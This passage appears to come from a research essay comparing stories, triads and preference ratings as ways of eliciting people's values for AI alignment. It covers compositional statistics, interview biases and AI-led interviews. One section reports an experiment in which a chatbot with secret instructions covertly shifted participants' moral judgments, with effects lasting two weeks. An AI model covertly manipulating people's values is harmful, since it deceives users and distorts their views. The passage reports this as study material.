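A survey question asking Doreen how honest she had been with her father would invite a flattering answer. In *Whose voice?* (2013), a post on the blog of his company, The Cynefin Co, Snowden calls this problem "gifting and gaming". People who can see which answer the researcher wants may supply it or try to manipulate the outcome. His remedy is to make the labels all positive or all negative. Van der Merwe and colleagues also allow all-neutral labels. All three corners of Doreen's triad reflect well on her, so she can't improve her image just by moving away from a bad one.

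Dyads work similarly. Their ends are often exaggerations, such as too much and too little of the same quality. A dyad for Doreen might run from "told him everything at once, whatever the effect" to "kept him in the dark for his own good". Most people wouldn't want to be at either end, so they have to think about where the story belongs. Van der Merwe and colleagues also defend some deliberate ambiguity in the labels, because it makes people stop and use their own judgment.

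*The association between perceived psychosocial support and resilience among Venezuelan migrant women* calls the method robust against social desirability bias, on the grounds that the balanced options hide the most desirable response. But they hide it only if the three labels are about equally attractive. Doreen may feel that "being honest" sounds better than "keeping the family together", in which case the pressure to look good returns in a weaker form. A designer could check for this by asking a separate group how good each label would make a person look. Even a balanced triad would not stop Doreen from choosing a flattering story to tell.

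If all of a triad's corners are flattering, people also can't use it to record less flattering motives. Doreen may have waited until Sunday partly because she dreaded telling him, but she can't show that on this triad. She could show it on an all-negative triad, with corners such as "avoiding a hard conversation", "misleading someone" and "deciding for someone else". One triad captures only part of how someone interprets their story, so a project needs several, including some with unflattering labels.

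Ambiguity also makes answers harder to compare. If one carer reads "protecting someone" as shielding them from pain and another reads it as guarding their rights, they can place their dots in the same spot and mean different things. Raters had the same difficulty with the word "helpful". SenseMaker at least keeps each story attached to its dot, so a researcher who reads both stories may notice the difference.

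### The statistics of a triangle

For a dot in an equilateral triangle, each corner's share is the dot's distance from the opposite side divided by the triangle's height. A dot on a corner gives that corner a share of 1, and a dot in the centre gives each corner one third. Suppose Doreen's shares are 0.6 for protecting someone, 0.3 for being honest and 0.1 for keeping the family together.

The shares are relative, so they don't measure how strongly she felt. A dot in the centre could mean that all three things mattered enormously or that none of them mattered much.

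They also have to sum to 1, which distorts ordinary correlations. If a, b and c are the shares, then a + b + c is the same for everybody, and the covariance of a with that sum is zero:

Var(a) + Cov(a, b) + Cov(a, c) = 0

The variance of a is positive if people differ at all, so at least one of the covariances must be negative. If the three shares vary equally and each pair is related in the same way, every correlation is −0.5. Dots placed at random over the triangle would give this result. An analyst who forgot that the shares must add up to a fixed total might conclude that carers who value honesty care less about protecting people, when the question's format alone produced the correlation.

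The statistician John Aitchison addressed this kind of data in a paper read to the Royal Statistical Society in January 1982, and *Aitchison’s Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On* (2022) credits his book of four years later with establishing the field. His approach replaces shares with logarithms of their ratios. One version, the centred log-ratio, divides each share by the geometric mean of all three and takes the natural logarithm:

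clr(a) = ln(a / g), where g = (a × b × c)^(1/3)

For Doreen, g is the cube root of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1, or about 0.262. Her three shares (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) become about (0.828, 0.135, −0.963). A value is positive if that corner got more than her geometric mean and negative if it got less. The gap between the first two values is 0.693, which is ln 2, because she gave protection twice the weight of honesty. If the researcher dropped the third corner and rescaled the others to two thirds and one third, that gap would stay the same. The three new values always sum to zero, so correlating them with one another would bring back some of the original problem. Analysts can avoid this by working with the ratios between corners.

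To average many people's dots, an analyst can average the log-ratios and convert the result back into shares. This gives the same answer as taking the geometric mean for each corner and rescaling so the shares add up to 100%. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest the geometric mean for triads.

Neither kind of average helps when people disagree. Suppose 100 carers put their dots at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), close to protection, and another 100 put theirs at (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), close to honesty. The ordinary average is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), and the geometric version is about (0.425, 0.425, 0.150). No carer's dot is near either point. A developer who used the average would build a chatbot that gives protection and honesty equal weight, which none of the 200 carers did. The Cynefin Co's *Looking back at the Acorn Study; Part 3* gives an example from practitioners' own data, in which stories lie all along a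 dyad and bunch at its ends, while the mean falls almost exactly in the middle. Plotting the dots before averaging them shows both groups, which a reward model's single score can't do.

Log-ratios also can't be computed for a dot on an edge of the triangle, because one of its shares is zero and zero has no logarithm. Faugeras (2025), in *Log-Free Divergence and Covariance matrix for Compositional Data I*, calls zeros "a thorny issue" for Aitchison's approach and develops a method without logarithms. A common workaround is to replace each zero with a small number, but the result depends on the number chosen. For shares of (0.7, 0.3, 0), replacing the zero with 0.01 gives a log-ratio of about 4.25 between the first corner and the third, while 0.001 gives about 6.55. The problem is milder for dots close to an edge, but small movements there can still change the ratios a lot. If a finger slips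 and moves a dot from (0.495, 0.495, 0.010) to (0.490, 0.490, 0.020), the ratio of the first share to the third falls from 49.5 to 24.5. People who feel strongly will often put their dots on or near an edge, so an analyst should check whether a finding holds under different treatments of these dots.

### Do tellers and experts agree?

If tellers are to replace expert coders, it helps to know how often the two would disagree. The most direct evidence comes from Story Booth, a University of Pittsburgh archive in which patients and caregivers record stories about their health and care. *Comparing survey data to qualitative themes in patient stories* (Shah, Hamm and colleagues, 2023) compared how tellers and experts classified 83 of these stories. The tellers answered a survey and the experts coded the stories, both recording which of 38 classifications fitted each story. The classifications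 covered the part of the body, the type of disorder and the type of healthcare experience.

Shah and colleagues treated the experts as correct and calculated two figures. Sensitivity is the share of stories the experts put under a topic that the tellers also put there. Specificity is the share of stories the experts left out of a topic that the tellers also left out. For parts of the body and types of disorder, sensitivity was typically 64% to 95% and specificity 73% to 99%. For types of experience, the ranges were 48% to 93% and 30% to 79%. At 30% specificity, if the experts found a type of experience absent from 60 stories, the tellers would have claimed it for 42 of them.

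So tellers and experts mostly agreed about whether a story concerned the heart or the lungs, but agreed much less about what sort of experience it was. Asking about values is more like asking about the sort of experience. It isn't clear who was wrong when they disagreed, though. People can be mistaken that their story is about heart disease, but if they say it is about not being listened to and an expert can't find that in the transcript, the expert may have missed it, or the teller may have been thinking of something they never said aloud. Low specificity could also mean that people ticked boxes generously, as survey respondents tend to. The study can't separate these explanations, and because it used topic categories rather than triads, it gives little evidence about where people put their dots.

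Snowden would side with the tellers. In a post for The Cynefin Co, he criticizes what he calls "the content heresy", the belief that a text contains its own meaning. In his view, an expert who codes Doreen's words without asking her has only part of the evidence. That seems right for her "not yet", which could be kind or evasive depending on what she was thinking.

Language models now offer a cheaper way to code stories, but the same objection applies to them. *Topic-Aware Summarization of Lived Health Care Experiences* (2026) used a statistical topic model and a Llama language model to sort and summarise 50 Story Booth recordings by African American tellers. The system found 40 topics, and the researchers dropped 14 that were redundant or hard to label. The most common of the remaining 26 was "health care experience", which covered 38 of the 50 stories and conveys almost nothing about them.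 GPT-4 rated the topic summaries as highly accurate and free of fabrication, and two experts who checked four topics agreed with it moderately or better. But GPT-4 compared those summaries with summaries of the individual stories, so it could not catch mistakes already in the story summaries. A system like this can help a researcher find every story about caregiving, but it is much less clear that it could identify what caregiving meant to the tellers.

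### When a language model helps with the writing

Many people find it hard to write even a short account of something that happened to them. In *Micro-narratives*, Skeggs, Mehta and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the draft. Their chatbot asks a fixed set of questions about an experience, such as what happened and how the person felt. The model then extracts the answers and turns them into three versions of a short first-person story, meant to differ only in tone. The person picks the version that sounds most like them and can ask for changes.

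Two pilots tested the method with people aged 18 to 20 in the UK, on difficult experiences with social media. In the first, 100 participants invented stories instead of describing real experiences, so that a clumsy reply from the chatbot would not hurt them. Of these participants, 90% found the method very or quite helpful for putting the experience into words. The second pilot, with 30 people over two weeks, mainly served to adjust the voice of the stories. Participants liked a version that sounded like a friend and found a "goth" one gimmicky.

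In the main study, 254 participants described real experiences, some starting with a chatbot and others with an open text box, and then everyone tried the other method. After the first task, the chatbot group rated their method about 22 points higher than the text box group did for helping them articulate the experience, 14.5 points higher for capturing their feelings and 12 points higher for capturing the facts. When participants compared the two methods directly, about 82% (odds of 4.57 to 1) found it easier to capture their experience with the chatbot, but only about 64% thought it captured their own voice better. Participants were also 21.5 points more worried about privacy with the chatbot.

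These are good results for a method of eliciting stories, but they measure how participants felt about the process. Skeggs and colleagues did not report on the content of the stories, so we can't tell from this study whether the chatbot's versions were truer or more detailed. The chatbot also both asked about the experience step by step and wrote it up, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. The questions alone may have produced much of the benefit.

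When a model drafts a person's story, it may add values the person did not express. In the first pilot, one participant wrote that an experience "made me feel sad and lazy". The model's version had the person feeling "a bit sad and lazy like I wasn't living up to my potential". Skeggs and colleagues found no outright inventions, and more than ten participants liked such elaboration, though two objected to it. But living up to one's potential is a value, and this participant had not mentioned it. A developer reading the finished story would credit the person with a concern that came from the model. Asking the person to approve the text only partly guards against this, because annotators have failed to notice when researchers swapped their preference labels. Skeggs and colleagues suggest also saving the person's original words and edits, so that a developer can see who wrote which parts. With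 that precaution, a similar tool could help raters write a short account before they label AI answers.

Their method also involves less self-interpretation than SenseMaker, because the person chooses and corrects the wording but does not place the story on any scale. *Youth Perspectives on Social Media Harms* used a micro-narrative method to collect 901 accounts from 18- to 22-year-olds in the UK and US, which the researchers sorted into four types of harm by qualitative analysis. Counts based on these types therefore rely on the researchers' interpretation rather than the storytellers' own.

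### What the researchers still decide

Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that self-interpretation "reduces researcher bias", and the practitioners' wiki quotes them. It does remove one source of bias, since nobody has to guess from Doreen's words what she meant. But Snowden's own account in *Whose voice?* shows that the researcher still has influence through the triads. He writes that traditional researchers apply their theory when they tag the stories, whereas SenseMaker represents the theory as triads. Doreen can put her dot anywhere she likes within a triangle that someone else chose.

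The prompt has an influence even earlier, when people choose which story to tell. Yle asked for an experience "which you hope might be of interest to others". Many of the stories were about feeling cut off from society, colleagues or family, and Mattila suggests that the wording may have led people to think of things that others don't know or care about. Tuija Aalto, Yle's head of social media, thought that many people would have told an entirely different story in another frame of mind. The answers also came only from people who had seen Yle's news story. If a chatbot developer asked carers about "a time you had to break bad news", the collection would be full of difficult conversations but would not show how often carers face them.

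Researchers can share these decisions. The team in Zimbabwe designed its scales with adolescent girls and adults from the community, and local staff of the charity Plan International checked that the scales suited the setting. This should make the corners less likely to miss what people care about, but somebody still has to choose who takes part in the design, and the girls who join a workshop may not be typical.

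The search for patterns can also introduce bias. SenseMaker lets researchers correlate every scale with every other, which its practitioners consider a strength because it can reveal unexpected links. But 20 unrelated scales form 190 pairs, and about ten of them would pass the usual 5% test by luck. A researcher can then find a story to illustrate almost any of them. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn against dipping into the stories at random, describe the numbers as indicative at best and recommend testing any hunch in other ways. They consider the method suitable for exploring how ideas are related, but not for measurement or for showing causes. This seriously limits its use for setting an alignment target, which needs something closer to a measurement. No arrangement of scales can correct for people misremembering events or being mistaken about their own motives.

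Most of the enthusiasm for SenseMaker, a proprietary tool, comes from people with a stake in it. Cognitive Edge, which now trades as The Cynefin Company, sells it. Snowden co-wrote *Making Sense of Complexity*, another co-author worked for the company at the time, and three more offered consulting on the tool. The paper declares these interests and is also open about failures. It reports that in one project participants abandoned the survey and the people who had commissioned the study gave up on it. For this it cites a working paper from a water and sanitation project, subtitled "A Method Tested and Rejected".

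The practitioners also openly acknowledge the ethical risks. They warn on their wiki that merely proposing a project can raise hopes that something will be done, and that a project's design can reflect a wish to manipulate respondents. They add that short snippets may be enough to plot patterns but still muffle the voices the method is supposed to amplify. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that readers could work out where an anonymous story came from and use it against the teller. In 2019, anyone with a project's access code could read even the stories whose tellers had asked for confidentiality.

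Snowden addresses the privacy problem by letting people withhold the story and share only their placements, which he regards as the primary meaning. That would protect Doreen, whose account mentions Len, Jean and the hospital and would be easy for a neighbour to recognise. But the developer would see only her placement, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and wouldn't know that Doreen's father was confused.

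## Are stories less biased than ratings and surveys?

Stories avoid some of the biases of surveys, share others and add a few of their own. When people answer in their own words, they don't have to fit a researcher's list of options, and the question can be worded without hinting at a desirable answer. But tellers can misremember events or flatter themselves, just as survey respondents can. Telling a story also takes effort, which puts some people off, and often involves an interviewer, who may change what the teller thinks.

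### Why people misreport their own motives

To learn Doreen's values from her story, a developer has to know why she waited until Sunday. Sociologists face the same problem when they ask people why they left school or emigrated. *Using Interviews to Understand Why* (Small and Cook, 2021) describes five ways the answer can go wrong and gathers the methods researchers use to prevent these errors.

Deception is the most obvious source of bias in stories. Dorothy Sims, a mother in Hochschild and Machung's study of household labour, said that she and her husband shared the housework and childcare. At dinner, her husband asked when she wanted him to put the baby to bed. After a long silence, Dorothy glanced at the researcher and replied, "So, what do we think?" Researchers try to prevent deception by interviewing people more than once, or by opening with a remark that makes an embarrassing answer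 acceptable. An interviewer could tell Doreen that many carers put off giving bad news, but she might then say that she had done so even if she hadn't. Her sister Jean could confirm what happened, but not Doreen's motives.

Recall error affects honest people too. Viterna, who interviewed women about joining the guerrillas in El Salvador, worried that belonging to the movement had changed how they saw their past. The interviews therefore began with concrete facts, such as where each woman had lived and how many children she had, and only then turned to why she had joined. Asking about the last occasion instead of a typical one also helps. Brenner got more accurate answers by asking people when they had last gone to a religious service than by asking how often they went, because many took the "how often" question to be about what kind of person they were.

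Asking about the last occasion also gives people less freedom to pick a story that flatters them. For example, a chatbot could ask Doreen about the last time she had to give someone bad news. The last time may have been trivial, though.

Reasonableness bias is people's tendency to give a sensible motive they didn't have at the time. Some people who ran out of a house during an explosion said they had wanted to get out before it blew up. But nothing about the first blast suggested that more would follow, so they were explaining their flight by something they learned afterwards. An interviewer can only catch this by knowing exactly what happened and when. Interviewers can also ask how a specific case would have gone if one detail had been different. Cook interviewed parents in rural China who said they valued sons and daughters equally, but their answers revealed a difference when Cook asked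 how their plans for more children would have changed if a particular son had been a daughter. Doreen could similarly say whether she would have told her father on the ward if his head had been clear.

Intentionality bias leads people to describe something unplanned as a decision. Small studied whom people confide in, and found that several had talked to someone who happened to be around. When asked why they chose that person, people seldom said they didn't know, and the question encouraged reasons such as "he is a good listener". Asking how the conversation came about let people say it was unplanned. Doreen may never have decided to wait six days. She may have said "not yet" once and found it harder to correct each morning. If a chatbot asked why she waited, she would probably give a reason anyway.

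Single-motive bias is the tendency to stop at the first adequate explanation. A Salvadoran woman told the researcher Menjívar that she had stayed in San Francisco, instead of joining her husband in Washington, because she had heard it snowed there. When Menjívar pressed her at their next meeting, she said she had found babysitting work and could support herself, which was a more powerful reason. The remedy is to ask whether anything else played a part. SenseMaker's triads partly do this by having storytellers weigh three motives at once, but the designer chooses all three.

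Small and Cook found that most of the recent interview studies they listed did not explicitly discuss these problems. They also caution that remedies based on wording are only as good as the psychological evidence behind them.

Better questions won't help if people have no access to the causes of their own behaviour. Small and Cook cite the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people who wrongly explain what they did in an experiment tend to give reasons that seem plausible. They may take these reasons from their culture. Doreen could sincerely say that she was protecting her father because that is what a good daughter would be doing. Self-interpretation doesn't prevent this. Preference labels have an advantage here, because a rater can pick an answer without knowing why.

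How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to know. To predict what Doreen will do next time, the developer needs the real cause of her delay, but her explanation can still reveal a good deal about what she would stand by, even if it was not the cause. However, if many tellers give the same common reasons, their values will look more alike than they are.

People also vary in how much they manage the impression they make, and this shows in their life stories. Among 396 people who described a high point, a low point and a turning point, scores on a measure of impression management were associated with differences in the wording and themes of the low points. The association was clearer among women than men, and the association with themes was clearer in written accounts than in spoken ones. A chatbot that asks carers to type an account of a hard time would collect written low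 points, the kind of story in which self-presentation was most visible.

### Stories and questionnaires about hardship

In *Broadening our Understanding of Adversarial Growth*, Blackie, Weststrate and colleagues (2023) directly compared stories with questionnaires about growth after hardship, meaning the positive changes people report in themselves, their relationships or their outlook. Growth is not the same as values, but studying it raises the same problem, because most people would like to think they have grown.

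The usual questionnaire about growth after hardship lists only positive changes, such as "greater self-reliance", and asks how much each one occurred. Earlier experiments found that this inflates the answers. People reported more growth on it than on a neutrally worded questionnaire, even when the hardship was a cracked phone screen.

Blackie and colleagues asked 224 American college students and 187 people recruited online to write about a very stressful event. The prompt did not mention change. A trained coder scored each account from 0 (no sign of growth) to 3 (strong themes of growth). A second coder scored a fifth of the accounts and agreed closely with the first. Participants also filled in the positive questionnaire and the neutral one, which let them report that things had got better, got worse or stayed the same.

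On the positive questionnaire, 82% to 83% of people showed some growth, compared with 43% to 46% on the neutral questionnaire and 36% to 48% in the stories. These percentages are only roughly comparable, because an average of 1 counted as growth on both questionnaires, even though the positive scale runs from 0 to 5 and the neutral scale from −3 to 3. Still, neutral wording seems to have lowered reported growth about as much as storytelling did. A developer worried about leading questions could therefore get much of the benefit by rewording the questions instead of collecting stories.

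People whose stories showed more growth also tended to report more of it on the questionnaires. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.40, so the two methods shared roughly 5% to 16% of their variation, which is too little for one to replace the other.

Blackie and colleagues preregistered the prediction that the stories would reveal something about well-being that the neutral questionnaire missed, but they found no sign of this. In the online sample, the neutral questionnaire and story length together explained 24.2% of the variation in well-being, and adding the story's growth score barely improved the prediction. Among the students, the questionnaire and story length explained 6.5%, and the growth score again made no detectable difference. The growth score predicted well-being on its own, but the questionnaire already contained that information.

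The comparison was somewhat unfair to the stories. Participants also reported their well-being on questionnaires, so a habit such as choosing high numbers would strengthen the link between the two sets of questionnaire answers. Blackie and colleagues adjusted for the length of each story, which may have removed real information, since it takes words to describe growth. They also reduced each story to a single number from 0 to 3. The result is evidence against using that score to predict well-being, but much weaker evidence against using anything else in the stories.

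The stories did reveal changes that the questionnaires had left out. Some people wrote about accepting what they could not change, and others about putting their own health first or walking away from harmful relationships. But nobody wrote about spiritual change, which the positive questionnaire includes. It may still have mattered to some of them, since people answering an open prompt write only what comes to mind and seems worth including.

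Stories also have biases that tick boxes don't. Longer accounts received higher growth scores, with a correlation of 0.23 in both samples, so a fluent writer may appear to have grown more than a terse one. Culture also affects the plot. Blackie and colleagues cite research showing that Americans tend to tell stories of redemption, in which something good comes out of something bad, and that people in some European countries favor them less. An American carer might end her story with a lesson because such stories usually do.

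### When the interviewer changes the answer

Self-administered surveys limit the interviewer's influence by giving everyone the same wording, though *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026) notes that this also leaves little room to clarify or elaborate. A chatbot can ask Doreen about her father's confusion or her sister's part in the decision, but its questions can also influence her.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how much a chatbot can change people's moral judgments when it tries to persuade them. They recruited 53 people, aged about 23 on average, at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes,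 speaking aloud and reading its replies, and then rated the act again.

In four of the conversations, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the rating. If the participant had given a score above 5, it argued for leniency, and if the score was below 5, it argued for strictness. After a score of exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. The other four conversations were about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Between 14 and 16 days later, 47 participants rated the acts once more. These are the average ratings for the 26 people who had all three kinds of conversation:

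| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral subject | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Teng and colleagues report large immediate changes, with a Cohen's d (a measure in standard deviations) of 0.74 towards leniency and 1.58 towards strictness. Their overall index, which compared how far people moved in the chatbot's direction with how far they moved after neutral talk, showed smaller effects, with a d of 0.18 just after the conversation and 0.41 two weeks later. Participants found the two kinds of chatbot about equally likable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that people did not notice the persuasion. This evidence is indirect, since people can notice an attempt to persuade them and not mind it.

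The change in ratings after talking to the chatbot could be due to chance, because the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat them. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this, because their average rating was close to the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but a larger study should assign the direction of persuasion at random.

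An interviewer with this much influence can't simply measure values, because the answer after an interview has several parts:

answer after interview = earlier view + change caused by the interview + random error

A developer who sees only the final answer can't separate them. As with ratings, averaging many answers won't remove a bias that they all share. Retesting doesn't help either, because a person whose view has shifted and stayed there will give the same answer twice. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the acts people had judged harshly and those they had judged mildly shrank from 4.30 points to 2.66. The later ratings alone would have suggested that these people made weaker moral distinctions than they had made five minutes earlier. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) warns in general terms that AI can make it harder to distinguish measuring opinion from manufacturing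 it.

A developer collecting values would presumably tell the chatbot to stay neutral. Teng and colleagues did not test a neutral conversation about the moral act itself, so their results don't show how much a neutral chatbot would still influence people. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*. In December 2024, they asked 2,243 American adults about immigration and tariffs, randomly assigning them to five groups. One group answered only multiple-choice questions, and another also explained each answer in a text box. The other three groups talked to an AI interviewer before, after or instead of the multiple-choice questions. The interviewer had instructions to ask no leading questions and no more than three follow-ups.

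Even this interviewer changed some answers. People who talked to it first were 0.35 points more supportive, on a seven-point scale, of letting undocumented immigrants stay if they met certain requirements. It had no such effect on answers about tariffs. People interviewed after the multiple-choice questions were more likely to change their answers later in the survey than people who had only answered multiple-choice questions, by 13 percentage points for immigration and 8 for tariffs. The changes tended towards the ends of the scale, but the average movement was tiny, at 0.064 points for immigration and 0.045 for tariffs.

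Part of this effect may come from having to give reasons. People who explained themselves in a text box were 6 points more likely to change their answer about immigration and 3 points more likely for tariffs, although the second figure could be due to chance. Austin and colleagues doubt there is a clear way to say whether the first answer or the considered one is the person's "true" attitude. If Doreen changes her mind because a question made her think, her later answer is arguably better evidence of what she values, but it is worse evidence if she changes it because the chatbot responded favorably to one of her reasons. Her score could be the same in both cases, so a developer would have to read the conversation to find out why she changed her mind, and even then might not be able to tell.

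The interviewer also did not follow its instructions in about half of the interviews. In more than 95% of these cases, it asked two questions at once, and people answered both a little over 60% of the time. Corrections and disagreement are more likely to bias an answer, and they appeared in about 6% and 5% of interviews, respectively. A language model checked the interviews for these violations, and when the researchers read the passages it flagged, they found that many were harmless requests for examples.

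The best protection is to ask everyone a few fixed questions but interview only some people, chosen at random. The difference between the two groups' answers then estimates the interviewer's average effect. Measuring how much Doreen in particular has changed would require asking her the same question before and after the interview. But asking first affects what people talk about later. Austin and colleagues found that supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production when they had answered the multiple-choice question first, and more likely to mention protecting jobs when the interview came first. Since neither order is neutral, a developer should randomize the order.

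The AI interviewer should also stay the same throughout a project. While preparing *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) moved their tested instructions from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5. The interviews lost focus and ran too long, with too many follow-up questions, so the researchers went back to GPT-4o. A company that switched models halfway through a project might mistake the effect of the new model for a change in people's values.

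### Who takes part and who finishes

Asking people for more than a click drove few of them away in Austin and colleagues' experiment. Of the 2,253 people who began, 10 dropped out, all before the part with the interviewer. A typical session took about 14 minutes when it opened with the AI interview and under 7 with only multiple-choice questions, though everyone received the same three dollars. People who met the AI interviewer rated their satisfaction only 0.06 points lower on a seven-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants take online surveys for money, so they might put up with more than unpaid chatbot users would. About 43% were Democrats and 21% Republicans, and the researchers recruited fewer people over 60 than they had wanted.

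Wuttke and colleagues had more trouble keeping participants. They assigned 1,039 people in Germany to discuss migration with an AI interviewer by voice, by text or by whichever they preferred, but could analyse only 571. They lost about a quarter because participants had to type an identification number by hand and the researchers could not always match the records. Many others gave up, especially those who had to speak. Only 55.6% of people in the voice interviews reported no difficulty giving answers, compared with 79.4% in the text interviews. Most of those who had a choice chose text.

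The people who did speak said far more, with a median of 556 words in voice interviews compared with 222 in text, and they used simpler language. Typed answers grew noticeably shorter after about the tenth exchange, which suggests that people were getting tired. A developer who pools spoken and typed accounts therefore needs to watch for the effect of length. If coders find more in longer stories, as they did in the hardship study, a carer who talks will seem to care about more things than one who types.

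People who finished the interview rated it as more motivating than the standard survey that followed, and a large majority said it captured their views better. Yet many, especially those who had typed their answers, would prefer the survey next time. Those who had chosen to speak strongly preferred the interview. These opinions exclude people who gave up, so they probably overstate how popular the method would be with the public.

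The interviews did produce richer answers. In Austin and colleagues' study, interviewed people gave an average of 0.75 more reasons for their views on immigration, and 0.63 more for tariffs, than people who explained their views in a text box. They also used more than twice as many words. Social Science Space describes AI-led interviews about what gives life meaning, in which people wrote 142% more than in ordinary text boxes. The researchers had not expected caring for pets to come up about as often as religion and spirituality, and a questionnaire writer could easily have left pets out.

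However, much of this material is not narrative. Wuttke and colleagues sorted what people said about migration by type of argument. Claims and judgments made up 51% to 58% of it, depending on the party a person supported, while anecdotes made up 9% to 11%. When a chatbot asks people for their opinions, they mostly give opinions, though at greater length than in a survey. A developer who wants to hear about an experience has to ask for one, ideally a specific event, because the remedies for faulty memory and invented motives work best on those.

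To see who drops out, a developer can start with a few fixed questions and let people choose between speaking and typing. If Doreen's father wakes up and she leaves the chatbot after two minutes, the developer loses her story but can still compare her first answers with those of the carers who had time to finish.

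## Do stories capture context that ratings miss?

A method of eliciting values is sensitive to context if it records how a person applies different values, or applies the same value differently, as the situation changes. For example, if Doreen's father had been lucid, her concern for him might have led her to tell him about Len's death at once. If Len had been dying rather than dead, she might have acted on a different value, because her father could still have said goodbye.

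A preference label includes the prompt the rater saw, but not which part of it affected the rater's choice. People can often explain this in a few words, but it is harder to show that their explanation holds in the next situation.

### What people ask for in their own words

Besides its sliders and ratings, the PRISM survey asked people to imagine instructing an AI and to describe in two to five sentences how it should behave, whatever the task. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed all 1,500 answers, which averaged 40 words. One researcher coded each answer for the values it requested or rejected, using a list based on Schwartz's theory and adapted to AI.

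Many answers came with conditions. One person wanted no abusive language "unless expressly requested", and another wanted an AI that "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Conditions like these separate what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report that people often made this distinction, but they give no count. The nearest figure is the 12% who asked for some kind of customisation, which includes people who only wanted a model to learn their tastes. The question also encouraged conditions by asking people to specify how the AI should adapt to contexts such as professional help and storytelling.

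Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that choices between two answers cannot capture such distinctions. That seems too strong, since a reward model could learn them from enough labels. But a dataset may have hardly any labels for unusual requests, even though a person can state the rule in one sentence.

People's own words also show when they mean different things by the same word. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49% of respondents, followed by friendliness and care at 23%. Most people who wanted truth just used words like "factual" or "accurate", but those who said more wanted different things. Some wanted every side of a question so that they could make up their own minds, while others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts. A smaller group referred to science or peer review, and some wanted facts that are unpopular or that "political correctness" might suppress. All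 of these people could have scored 100 on PRISM's slider for factual answers, but a chatbot that gave only the expert consensus on a disputed medical treatment would please some of them and annoy others.

The ratings are a poor guide to what people meant by truth. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found that 12 contained factual claims and nine of those 12 had at least one error. Twice, the user picked the answer with the most errors. In another conversation, a user dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda. These are only a few cases, but raters who can't check an answer can't reward it for being true, even if they want true answers.

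The open answers have gaps too, because people wrote whatever came to mind first. Someone who didn't mention politeness may have taken it for granted. The answers are also mostly instructions rather than stories. In one exception, a participant who objected to AI refusals described a chatbot refusing to help them role-play coming out to a transphobic parent. Unlike the instruction "fewer refusals", this story shows a developer a situation in which hostile words from a chatbot would have helped the person who asked for them.

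Someone still has to work out which values a text expresses, and readers can disagree. When a second researcher coded a tenth of the PRISM answers, the two researchers agreed with a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) had five people read 50 short texts in which residents of a Dutch municipality justified their choices about energy policy. The readers agreed fairly well about the topic of each text (0.51) but hardly better than chance about the values behind it (0.014). They chose from a list of 54 values, which the researchers later grouped into 20, and such a long list makes agreement harder. Still, they disagreed even though the residents had given their reasons in their own words. This is an argument for having people interpret their own texts, although nobody in this study asked the residents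 to do so.

### Telling a story before labelling

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested whether telling a story changes the labels a person gives afterwards, in *Activating the Annotator*. Their method, AXLE, adds a short interview before labelling. They recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada; 60 went through AXLE and 44 formed a control group. Each person rated ten short posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale from "not harmful" to "clearly harmful", which produced 1,040 labels.

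The AXLE group first read a brief scene, such as a heated town meeting about housing for undocumented migrants. A chatbot then asked about their connection to the subject for up to five turns, following up on specific things they had said. A language model turned the conversation into a first-person micro-narrative of 174 words on average. Participants reviewed it and could reopen it while labelling posts. The control group labelled the same posts without the scene, interview or narrative. Everyone explained each label in at least 50 words and rated how relevant their identity or experience felt to the post.

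The 30 posts were synthetic, and the researchers chose them to be ambiguous. One reads, "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." None contains slurs or threats, and someone with direct experience of the group concerned had to be plausibly able to read each post differently from an outsider. Munir and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound. Stories would probably make less difference for posts that nearly everyone finds hateful or nearly everyone finds harmless.

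| Measure | AXLE group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Average relevance to own identity or experience (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 2.94 |
| Average entropy of harm labels per post, in bits | 2.05 | 1.88 |
| Agreement on harm (Krippendorff's alpha) | .066 | .111 |
| Median session, in minutes | 51.4 | 43.8 |

The AXLE group rated 25 of the 30 posts as more harmful than the control group did. A difference this large in average harm ratings would be fairly unlikely by chance (p = .029, comparing each person's average rating).

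Entropy measures how widely people's labels spread over the five categories:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of people who chose a category, and the sum runs over the categories that anyone chose. The entropy is 0 bits if everyone picks the same category, 1 bit if people split evenly between two, and about 2.32 bits, the maximum, if they spread evenly over all five. Both groups were close to that maximum. An entropy of 2.05 bits corresponds to an even spread over about 4.1 categories, and 1.88 bits to about 3.7. Small groups tend to produce lower entropy, and the control group for the immigration posts was smaller (20 people against 36), but a standard correction suggests that this explains only about 0.02 bits of the 0.17-bit difference.

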